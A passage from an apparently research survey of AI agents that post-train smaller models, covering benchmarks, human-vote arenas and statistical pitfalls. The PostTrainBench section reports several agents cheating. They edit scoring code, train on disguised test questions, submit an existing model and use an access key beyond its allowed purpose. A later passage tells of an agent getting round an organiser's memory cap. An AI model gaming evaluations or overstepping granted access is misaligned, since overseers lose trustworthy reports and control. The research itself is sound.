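| R-Zero, 4B, mathematics | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| R-Zero, 8B, mathematics | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Self-Questioning, 3B, multiplication | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| Self-Questioning, 3B, algebra | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| Self-Questioning, 3B, programming | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| SEAL, 7B, facts from one passage | 7.0 | 14.3 |

Training the model to choose helped in every row, although the difference in multiplication is smaller than the variation between runs. Untrained choices gave more than two thirds of the gain in four of the seven rows. For these small models, a fresh supply of problems and a way to mark the answers often helped more than learning which problems to set.

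Human choices were usually at least as good as the model's. Training on problems from people worked slightly better than training on the model's own in R-Zero and in the ordinary 7-billion-weight version of Absolute Zero, and settings chosen by people beat SEAL's on the puzzles. The main exception is Absolute Zero's coding version, which beat every model that started from the same weights and trained on problems selected by people. The human choices were careful work, though, and a system that nearly matches them without anyone writing problems could save a lot of labour.

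The experiments that gave models the most freedom provide the weakest evidence about whether that freedom helped. SIA's agent could choose the training algorithm, and Fan and colleagues' model could rewrite most of its own weights, but neither experiment included a version with fewer choices and the same number of attempts. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of SIA's gains, which were the largest of all on some tasks, came from Claude's decisions.

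## Agents that carry out post-training from start to finish

SIA's agent could choose how to train another model, but people gave it a verifier that scored every attempt. A training agent can also start with only a base model, a target benchmark and a time limit. It then has to find data, write and run the training code, and decide which checkpoint to submit.

### PostTrainBench

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, with internet access and one of four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The agents had to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. They received no starter code or training data and were told not to ask anyone for help. Each agent attempted all 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

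The agent can run the benchmark's scoring script at any time, so it gets much better feedback than the agents in *Aspire*, whose exam was hidden. It may look at the test questions but may not train on them or change the script, and any model it submits must be one it trained from the model provided.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train the base model Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions for the HumanEval benchmark. The base model got none of 20 sample questions right. Claude found a public collection of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove functions that appear in the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. This training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading. The model then scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, Claude trained on 30,000 examples,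 and the score rose to 37.3%. The timeout and the missing file gave Claude feedback on its own actions, while the two scores gave it feedback on how well the model had learned. Claude usage for the run cost $4.62.

### What the scores consist of

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the first version of the paper, from March 2026. The table compares the models it trained with the original base models and with the instruction-tuned assistants that the base models' makers, such as Google, built from them. Each score is an average over the four models.

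| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Makers' own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench-Easy) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
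| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

More than a third of the agent's gain in the weighted average comes from function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formatted command for a tool. Another quarter comes from GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. The base models scored far below 25% because they often failed to answer in the required form, and after training they scored about as well as guessing would.

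The second column sets a more demanding baseline by giving the same untrained models a few examples in the prompt and leaving out the chat format, which base models have never learned. On the six benchmarks other than function calling, they average 19.4%, slightly more than the 18.9% of the models Claude trained. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude because penalties for cheating lowered some of its scores, particularly in programming. Still, much of the training seems to have taught the models how to present answers. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach roughly 30% just by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its output, and that reaching 50% will be much harder.

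The scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. The best result rose to 27.9% in the conference version of *PostTrainBench*. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026.

Rank and colleagues highlight three cases in which a model trained by an agent beat the model maker's own version. On function calling, an agent's Gemma model scored 89% against 67% for Google's version, and an agent's SmolLM3 model scored 91% against 84%. On GPQA, an agent's Gemma model scored 33% against 31%, a lead of about nine questions out of 448 that could easily be luck. The function-calling leads are larger, but Google was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to teach one skill. The agent that produced the 89% model,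 GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained models on the function-calling benchmark's test questions in other runs, though the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check for cheating.

### Freedom that the agents barely used

The agents could use any training method, and nearly all chose supervised fine-tuning. Only agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning, always after a round of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents used preference training once, although it had raised Olmo 3's scores considerably. They spent their effort on data and settings, sometimes writing ten versions of the same training script.

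Many agents also stopped early. Some finished within two or three hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Longer runs tended to score higher, although Opus 4.5 gained little after the fifth hour.

The scaffold could matter as much as the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models' score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in both types of scaffold.

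### Rule-breaking and the judge

In early trials, OpenAI's Codex agent edited the scoring software to raise its results, and Claude downloaded a finished assistant instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues changed the instructions and added a judge, another AI agent that reads the code after each run and decides whether the training agent trained the model on test questions or used a forbidden model. If it did either, the run gets the untrained model's score.

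The new instructions did not stop the cheating. In a later group of agents, the audit flagged 23 cases of training on test material, spread over five agents. The researchers describe several kinds of violation:

- **Copying the test:** MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code gave the purpose as overfitting to GPQA.
- **Disguising the copies:** Claude Opus 4.6 put test problems into its training data as if they were new examples. In one case it changed the names of the functions and left the problems the same.
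- **Working backwards from the grading:** Kimi K2.5 read the criteria for the health benchmark and wrote training data to match them.
- **Submitting an existing model:** After its own attempts produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B assistant. It admitted this in a note in its code.
- **Using a key without permission:** Some benchmarks need an OpenAI model as a grader, so the agent had an access key for that purpose alone. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the restriction after two and a half hours. At about hour seven, after repeated failures, it used the key to generate training data.

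Some of this may have been accidental. Rank and colleagues think the rule about the key had dropped out of the agent's context by hour seven. The function-calling benchmark has a portion labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often missed this. Opus 4.6 also trained on a public dataset that happened to include problems derived from HumanEval. An accidental copy inflates the score as much as a deliberate one, so the judge doesn't need to establish intent. But its instructions cover only data and models, not the access key.

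Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general link is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags and MiniMax M2.5, one of the weakest agents, copied an entire test.

The penalty also doesn't deter an agent whose training run has failed, because that agent can expect roughly the base model's score anyway and loses nothing by cheating. This would matter more if a developer used the benchmark's scores as a reward for training better agents.

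### AutoTrainess: human experience as a set of tools

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, tested whether agents do better when people write down what they know about training. They gave the agent tools and rules for data preparation, training, evaluation, and planning with a log of past experiments. Before preparing data, for example, the agent must look at how the benchmark presents its questions. It must do a small trial run before a full one, and use an established training package instead of writing its own. After each evaluation, it reads 15 random answers and decides whether the failures come from the data, the training or the format of the prompt.

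The tools improved the PostTrainBench score for every agent that Yu and colleagues tested:

| Agent | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 in Codex gained 3.7 points, which is not much more than the normal variation between runs, since Rank and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.4 points for that agent. DeepSeek's gain of 7.5 points is more convincing. Both agents did better when the rules left them fewer choices, for example by specifying which software to use.

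Yu and colleagues also removed one group of tools at a time, using only the Qwen3-4B base model. The score fell from 32.6% to 29.1% without the data tools, 24.1% without planning and logging, 24.0% without the evaluation tools and 20.2% without the training tools. The last three scores are lower than the 26.7% the agent reached with no tools. This may be because the tools depend on each other, so that an incomplete set is worse than none, or because scores vary a lot from run to run.

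The agents' logs give some idea of what worked. A language model labelled what the agent did in each round, and the researchers counted how often each strategy coincided with an improvement:

| Strategy | Times used | Times with an improvement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data that resembles the benchmark | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| Changing the chat template | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| Training on the model's own outputs | 19 | 4 | 21% |
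| Choosing harder data | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| Matching the benchmark's prompts | 46 | 8 | 17% |
| Preference training | 35 | 1 | 3% |

Three of the five best strategies tailor the model to the test it is evaluated on. This is partly because agents worked mostly on formats and prompts in the first two hours, when improvements were easy to find. They tried preference training only later, on models that had already improved, so its poor record is weak evidence that the method is bad.

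Fitting a model to a test can come close to cheating. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent studies its failures on particular test questions and writes data to fix them. The agent in AutoTrainess does something similar when it reads a sample of test answers and uses the failures to plan its next dataset. AutoTrainess screens the data for leaked questions to keep the agent from copying the test, but a gain made this way may still not carry over to questions the agent has never seen.

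Most of what the agents tried failed. In one set of runs with all the tools, they evaluated newly trained models 111 times and kept 7 improvements, or about 6%. In the earlier worked example, the test began to do harm when the share of good changes fell to 16%. By the same arithmetic, a test would have to stop about nine in ten bad changes to avoid doing harm at 6%. A training agent with poor judgement can therefore still make progress if its test is strict and it has time for many attempts.

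Human know-how helped these agents, especially the weaker one. It only partly made up for a less capable model, since DeepSeek with the tools scored lower than GPT-5.4 without them. People can also write this know-how down once and reuse it, whereas they have to grade every answer separately. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead trains the agent itself to do post-training.

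### Pioneer Agent: repairing a model that is already in use

A company with a small model in service usually has a more specific problem than a low benchmark score. The model makes certain mistakes, and retraining it may fix those and cause others. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, describe a system for this job, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in charge. It starts from a log of the model's answers that a person or another program has marked right or wrong, and then works as follows:

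1. The agent groups the failures by type and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as failures due to a badly written prompt.
2. It writes new inputs to check that each remaining weakness is real.
3. It builds a dataset from corrected failures, similar-looking cases with different answers, and some of the old training data, which helps the model remember what it already knew.
4. It retrains from the base model. By default, it accepts the result only if the new version scores at least 96% on the old failures and breaks no more than two of the sampled cases that used to work.

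If a round makes the score worse, the agent goes back to the previous dataset and settings. It always restarts from the base model so that it can trace a new mistake to the current data. The AutoTrainess agents continued from their best checkpoint more often (322 times) than they restarted from the base model (133 times), which probably saved time but made the cause of a problem harder to find.

Atreja and colleagues tested Pioneer Agent in seven simulated deployments whose logs contained more and more bad data. It improved the model or preserved its performance in all seven, whereas retraining on everything in the logs lowered performance by up to 43 points. Retraining on everything is a weak baseline because it does not filter out bad examples, but the result does show how much a training loop can harm a model if nothing in it separates good data from bad. In another test, on sorting requests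 by what the user wanted, Pioneer Agent raised accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%.

The agent can also build a model from only a description of the task, and doing so improved on the base models by 1.6 to 83.8 points across eight benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a Llama model with 3 billion weights rose from 5.3% to 61.3% when it learned the answer format. Training on step-by-step reasoning raised this to 68.6%, and a further combination that included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, reached 72.6%. The next five attempts lowered the score, and the agent discarded them.

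Atreja and colleagues say that the agent discovered effective strategies, such as step-by-step reasoning, from feedback, without instructions to use any particular technique. Their own description of the system seems to contradict this. Its rules for text-generation tasks include having a stronger model write out step-by-step reasoning. Other rules set the proportions of the data mix and require the agent to rebuild the data if the score is below 80% and adjust the training settings if it is between 80% and 95%. The agent needed some skill to apply these rules to each case, but people had supplied much of the strategy.

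### Agent^2 RL-Bench: building a reinforcement learning loop

Agents can do fairly well on PostTrainBench with fine-tuning alone, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they can set up reinforcement learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *Agent^2 RL-Bench* to test this ability with six tasks at three levels. At the top level, the agent has to build a loop in which the model acts in an environment, collects its own attempts and learns from the results, because a fixed dataset is not enough.

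The best result was on ALFWorld, where the model being trained carries out household tasks in a text simulation. One agent fine-tuned the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning on fresh attempts, raising its score from 6.0 to 93.3. On DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the gain was 2.75 points, which is within the margin of error. Results depended heavily on the model behind the agent, and switching it while keeping the same scaffold could change the gain on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points.

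This kind of reinforcement learning gave the best final result only on ALFWorld. On the other tasks, supervised methods gave the best results within the fixed budget. The preference for fine-tuning in PostTrainBench may therefore have been partly a sensible response to a short deadline. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts to learn from, and an agent with ten hours may not be able to generate enough of them to make the method worthwhile.

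### What the agents chose and what people supplied

The six decisions from the ladder of human control show how much of the process these agents ran:

| Decision | PostTrainBench | AutoTrainess | Pioneer Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Agent | Agent, following people's procedure | Agent, following people's rules for the mix |
| Training method | Agent | Agent, within one training package | Agent, from methods that people set up |
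| Goal | People chose the benchmark | People chose the benchmark | People described the task or supplied the failures |
| Test | People | People | Agent when starting from a description; people supplied marked cases for a model in use |
| Computing budget | People set a limit, and the agent could stop early | People set a limit | People set a limit, and the agent could stop early |
| Release | Not part of the experiment | Not part of the experiment | An update had to meet conditions set by people |

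The agents therefore had control over the data and the method. In PostTrainBench and AutoTrainess they had no control over the goal or the final test, but Pioneer Agent had some. When it starts from a description, it writes its own test before training begins, and it can lower the 96% target if it decides that the remaining failures are beyond the model's ability. This saves computing time when more training wouldn't help, but an agent that sets both the test and the target could also use them to excuse its own poor work.

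The models these agents trained could not have done the agents' job. The largest in PostTrainBench have 4 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues found that even a 35-billion-parameter model was a subpar training agent. Some of the gains came from teaching the models answer formats or training them on a stronger model's reasoning, and neither would improve a frontier model much.

Doing well on a single benchmark is also a much narrower goal than building a good assistant. A model trained for ten hours on function calling may get worse at conversation or safety without its benchmark score falling. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) sets a broader task, in which one model has to do well on six benchmarks at once. In another experiment, RSI Arena, people vote on the assistants that agents train.

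An agent is more likely to help its successor by finding a better way to train than by producing a specialised small model. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests more directly whether an agent can find one. The agent gets four hours on one processor to improve the training algorithm in an existing research project, and it submits the code instead of a trained model. The researchers then run the code from scratch and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent cannot use. A better algorithm could in principle also train the agent's own successor, if it still works at the successor's size.

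## An experiment in which ten agents trained assistants and then received human votes

The agents in PostTrainBench knew which test their models would take and could run it whenever they liked. A company that builds an assistant has no such test, because its users can ask for anything. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents the harder job of training assistants without one. In the first stage, starting in late September 2026, the agents had wide freedom but no access to the final evaluation. In the second, each agent received people's votes on its model and had three more days to improve it.

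### Six days without a target benchmark

The agents were frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, all running in the same scaffold. They started from a base model with 30 billion weights that NVIDIA had published. Each agent had six days, although two joined about two days late. Each also had $300 for its own model calls and 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one AI processor) on a shared cluster of 64 processors.

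The agents were instructed to train the strongest model possible. They were told that a better model would earn a bonus, that cheating would earn a score of zero, and that the evaluation would use hidden test data and human judges. The instructions did not name a benchmark or mention safety.

Much of the work was engineering. NVIDIA had never trained the marker that ends an answer, so every agent had to teach its model to stop. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours dealing with memory errors, then wrote its own training software, which ran about seven times faster. Step 5 Preview could not submit its best checkpoint from the fifth day because it had cancelled the job that produced it, and the rules accepted only checkpoints from finished jobs.

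All ten agents fine-tuned their models on public collections of instructions and responses. Six then added preference training, which PostTrainBench's agents had tried only once. The longer deadline may explain the difference, although these agents were also newer.

The agents also seem to have cheated less. Huang and colleagues searched 37 million training records and concluded that no agent had trained on a benchmark's test set, though some public datasets shared questions with the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra and MiMo-V2.6-Pro found test questions in their own data and removed them without being asked. However, the agents had no named benchmark to copy, and the platform kept access keys out of their reach, so the good behaviour may be due more to the set-up than to the agents.

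### Measuring progress towards NVIDIA's assistant

NVIDIA had also turned the same base model into an assistant, which served as a reference. If $s_b(m)$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$, its progress on that benchmark is

$$g_b(m) = 100 \times \frac{s_b(m) - s_b(\text{base})}{s_b(\text{NVIDIA}) - s_b(\text{base})}$$

A model that matches the base model gets 0, and one that matches NVIDIA's assistant gets 100. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the base model scored 15.0, NVIDIA's assistant 33.3 and the model that GPT-6 Astra trained 27.7. GPT-6 Astra's model therefore closed 12.7 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 69%. Its overall progress is the median of this percentage across the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA's assistant led the base model by more than ten points.

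The median limits the effect of any one extreme result, but it doesn't show how widely the results varied. The Astra-trained model's median was 76%, and its individual results ranged from 14% on a set of competition mathematics problems to 116% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

The reference was also weaker than it could have been. NVIDIA's assistant can reason at length before it answers, and NVIDIA recommends that setting, but the researchers switched it off because most of the agents' models answered directly. With reasoning on, the assistant scored 74.7 on IFBench, and the Astra-trained model closed only 21% of the gap to that score.

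### Turning votes into ratings

For the human evaluation, visitors to a website wrote a question, read two anonymous answers and voted for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". Some of them were attending COLM, a research conference on language models, so the voters were not a typical sample of users. The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly for the person to have read both answers, which left 1,291. They based the ratings on the 795 of these votes that came from contests in which the models could not search the web.

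The ratings come from a standard statistical model of contests between pairs. It estimates the chance that model $A$ beats model $B$ as

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A - R_B) + \gamma \cdot z$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings, which average 1,000 across all models. The list $z$ describes how the two answers differ in length, list items, headings and bold text, and $\gamma$ holds the weights of these differences. The software fits the ratings and weights to the votes at the same time. When two answers have the same style, a model rated 100 points higher has a 64% chance of winning.

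Without the style term, a model could gain a lot just by writing more. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. But a longer answer may also be more complete, and the formula cannot separate useful detail from padding, so the adjustment may remove some real quality along with the bias.

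### What the agents achieved in six days

All ten agents produced working assistants. The ratings in the table control for style:

| Training agent | GPU-hours used | Median share of benchmark gap closed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
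| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| NVIDIA's own assistant | | 100% | 1,094 |

The Astra-trained model and NVIDIA's assistant appear to have similar ratings, but NVIDIA's joined the voting only on the third day, and the 95% interval for its rating runs from 990 to 1,200. Without the style adjustment, NVIDIA's assistant led 1,182 to 1,161.

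Agents that used more GPU time did not tend to get higher human ratings. The rank correlation between GPU-hours and ratings was −0.21, which with ten agents is indistinguishable from zero. By its own account, GPT-6 Astra needed only 8.7 GPU-hours to train the model it submitted. It spent about half its GPU time on a different approach that it never used. The other runs may still have been useful, since an agent may have to try several methods to learn which to keep.

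Gemini 3.8 Flash is the clearest case of an agent with plenty of freedom and poor feedback. It wrote a 60-question test and stopped at hour 12, when its model answered 59 of the questions correctly, leaving 981 GPU-hours unused. The final benchmarks showed how much the model could still improve, but the agent's test was too easy to reveal this.

Benchmark rankings matched the human ranking fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.73 before the style adjustment. WildBench, in which a language model grades chat answers, matched it almost perfectly (0.95), but competition mathematics scores did not predict it. People ranked Muse Spark's model eighth of the ten, although it scored 66.7 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, against 21.7 for NVIDIA's assistant without reasoning. Muse Spark's model had learned to reason at such length that it sometimes ran out of space before it answered.

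### Three more days, with the votes

In the second stage, each agent continued from its own model, with its old notes and code. It had 72 hours, 500 GPU-hours, half the earlier credit, and records of 213 to 276 contests involving its model. Each record contained the question, both answers and the vote, but not the other model's name. Nobody told the agents that people tended to prefer longer answers.

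Four agents turned the records into preference pairs, and four trained their models to imitate the answers people preferred, some of which came from opponents. GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 corrected answers and trained its model on them. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did not train on the records.

Visitors then compared the ten new models in a second arena. NVIDIA's assistant took part again, unchanged, so Huang and colleagues could compare each model's distance from it in the two arenas:

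| Training agent | Rating relative to NVIDIA's, before and after | Median answer length in tokens, before and after | Change in median benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −207 → −35 | 61 → 508 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | −160 → −62 | 326 → 322 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −92 → −24 | 342 → 460 | −18 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −156 → −96 | 269 → 375 | +3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −113 → −68 | 358 → 382 | +3 |
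| Grok 4.7 | −56 → −46 | 454 → 401 | −1 |
| GLM-5.3 | −70 → −61 | 523 → 414 | −2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1 → +7 | 519 → 305 | +11 |
| Kimi K3 | −112 → −125 | 394 → 468 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −69 → −83 | 335 → 322 | +4 |

Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. These gains are not independent, because every gap is measured against the same uncertain score for NVIDIA's assistant. If that score was 30 points too high in the first arena by chance, only five of the ten models really improved relative to NVIDIA's.

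The style adjustment also matters here. Without it, seven models narrowed the gap, and the Astra-trained model fell from 21 to 93 points behind NVIDIA's assistant as its answers became shorter. In an extra round of voting among three of the leading models, NVIDIA's assistant won 39 of its 65 contests with the Astra-trained model and lost 18.

DeepSeek's model made the largest gain. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens, a few short sentences, to 508. It still gained 172 points after the adjustment for length, so people probably liked more than the longer answers. Its score on a programming benchmark also rose from 14.9 to 26.9, which longer chat answers would not explain. But the agent had added new programming data to its training mix, so that improvement may have been unrelated to the votes.

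Other agents tried to please the voters more directly. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another chose checkpoints with a reward model that it had found to predict votes about as well as answer length did. The researchers found no attempts to manipulate the voters or the arena. Longer answers were not necessary to do well, since Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points without them.

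Benchmark scores barely changed, with a median change of 2 points of the gap, and the changes had no clear relation to changes in human ratings (a correlation of −0.19). The Astra-trained model rose from 76% to 87%, mainly because of a small gain on IFBench, equivalent to about 11 more questions out of 300. Its average progress over the same 12 benchmarks stayed at about 69%.

### Safety when nobody asks for it

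The researchers also tested the models on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so lower scores are safer. The base model scored 16.9 and NVIDIA's assistant 1.0. After the first stage, the models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse Spark scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4. The base model scored lower than these three partly because it is incoherent, and incoherent answers are rarely much help.

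In the second stage, the score of MiniMax's model rose from 2.6 to 24.5. People also preferred this version, so a developer who chose between the two by human rating would have released the more harmful one. MiniMax's agent was the only one that did not train on the votes, so they don't explain the increase. It trained on its model's own answers to public chat prompts and mathematics problems. Training on this harmless material may have made the model refuse less often, although nobody established the cause.

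The same stage made some models safer. DeepSeek's score fell from 12.2 to 1.2, even though the agent had instructed its model never to refuse a harmless request. Different measures also did not always agree. MiniMax's model became more honest under pressure, according to another benchmark, but more willing to help with harmful requests. Human preference was a poor guide to whether a model had become more or less safe.

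### The missing control group

The votes may well have helped, but every agent that received them also received three more days, more computing and more credit. No group of agents had the extra resources without the votes. MiniMax's 68-point gain shows why this matters, since a model could clearly improve without training on the records. (The agent might still have learned something by reading them.)

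*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback within conversations, giving models up to ten attempts at each problem. On competitive programming, the share of problems solved rose by 35.1 points with feedback from the best available teacher model and by 17.8 points with no teacher, so about half the apparent benefit of feedback came from trying again. Extra training time may not help in the same way. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), which tests agents that choose training data, 23 runs continued after reaching their best score, and 18 of them ended with a worse candidate.

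The experiment also can't show how much the agents' own choices mattered, because all ten chose their data and methods and there was no standard recipe with the same budget to compare them with. Most of the agents fine-tuned on the same few public datasets, so a simple script written by a person might have produced a comparable assistant. NVIDIA's assistant can't serve as that comparison because NVIDIA did not work within the agents' limits.

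Four versions of the second stage would separate the two ingredients, with every version starting from the same first-stage model:

| | Agent chooses data and method | People fix the recipe in advance |
|---|---|---|
| With votes | The experiment as it happened | The same preference training on every model's votes |
| Without votes | The agent gets only the extra time and budget | The same further training on public data |

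The difference between the rows would measure the effect of feedback, and the difference between the columns the effect of agency. The records also contain opponents' answers, which a model can learn from even without votes, so as a further control, some agents should get the full records with the votes shuffled.

Other researchers have run parts of this comparison. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) gives agents that write game-playing programs different feedback but the same budget. In all three games, detailed replays led to stronger players than bare results. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a control in which agents keep their freedom and the current best code but lose the record of earlier trials. Removing the record from their instructions was not enough, because in an ordinary run more than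 half of the agents' readable commands accessed the shared files that held it. The agents in RSI Arena could browse the internet, so researchers would need to keep a group without votes from finding the published results.

The comparison would also need many more votes. If feedback adds 28 rating points, the better of two models should win about 54% of their contests. Reliably detecting an advantage that small takes roughly 1,200 votes for a single pair of models, about as many as each arena collected for all its models. Spreading those votes over ten pairs could show whether feedback helps on average, but not which agents use it well. Each agent also ran only once, and repeating the runs would show how much of a gain was luck.

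Even a clear result would be about agents improving other models rather than themselves. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights at the end as at the start, and none of the assistants trained the next one. Huang and colleagues propose testing whether improved models can do the later research. People also kept several of the decisions on the ladder of human control. They set the goal, the rules, the budgets and the final evaluation. The organisers intervened once during the first stage, capping the memory per processor because agents were reserving so much that processors stood idle. One minute later, Grok 4.7 began to request two processors for each evaluation job instead of one, which let it reserve more memory than before.

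## Telling real gains from false ones

A self-improvement loop keeps whatever scores best, so it also keeps changes that raise the score without improving the model, whether through luck, a leaked test question, a judge's taste or a trick that exploits a flaw in the test. All of these problems have remedies, but most require extra testing, computing or human work.

### The luckiest of twenty checkpoints

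Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints that are equally good, each with a 50% chance of getting any test question right. The developer scores them all on 200 questions and keeps the best. Each score has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

On average, the highest of 20 such scores is about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore appears to score 56.6%, which is 6.6 points above its true score. With 30 questions, as in one year's AIME competition, the false gain is about 17 points.

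This calculation treats the 20 errors as independent, but checkpoints from the same run tend to get the same questions right, so the false gain is usually smaller. A longer test reduces the false gain only slowly, and getting it down to one point would take about 8,700 questions. Scoring the winner again on 200 questions that weren't used to choose it takes much less computation. That second score will be 50% on average, though it can easily be off by 3.5 points.

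A loop selects a winner in every round, usually with the same questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much this inflates the loop's scores, using Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw some of its failures and wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then compared the loop's own final score with the score of the final instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. The loop's score was 13 to 20 points too high when it chose versions with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

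Some of the reported gains were entirely false. When a newer Qwen model started from instructions that were already good, loops that used 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 points at classifying questions and 14.1 points at sorting bank customers' requests. The real changes were −2.2 and 0 points.

Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules for accepting a change beat simply keeping the highest-scoring version, including a rule that chose a version on half the questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions was a better check on progress. It took a tenth as much testing as the loop itself, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Hu and Tang estimate that a developer would need a few hundred questions to confirm a gain of only a few points.

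Questions also no longer provide a fresh test once a developer has used them to choose between candidates. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore finalize the shortlist before testing it on a separate set of questions. They split that set many times, each time using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. The result estimates how well the shortlist and selection rule together would do on new questions, without depending on a single candidate that may have scored well by chance.

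### Phantom Gains: testing a model that never changed

Average scores can hide the fact that a model has learned some problems while forgetting others. Researchers have therefore begun to track individual problems, but luck affects those results too. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Phantom Gains* by repeatedly testing an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as the trained versions. Any improvement in the untrained copy had to be measurement error.

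When tested with one answer to each of 200 mathematics problems, the untrained model seemed to learn 6 problems and forget 9. The researchers had set the model to always pick the most likely next token, which should produce the same answer every time, but the software was processing many requests together, and this can change the result. When the software handled one request at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4. When Xu and colleagues instead judged each problem by the share of correct answers in 128 attempts, only one problem seemed to change.

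A common test for new abilities was even less reliable. It counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model fails on all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least once. By this rule, 7 of the 25 AIME problems that the untrained model had previously failed became newly solvable without any training. This can happen by chance. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts, so the problem has a 20% chance of counting as a new ability.

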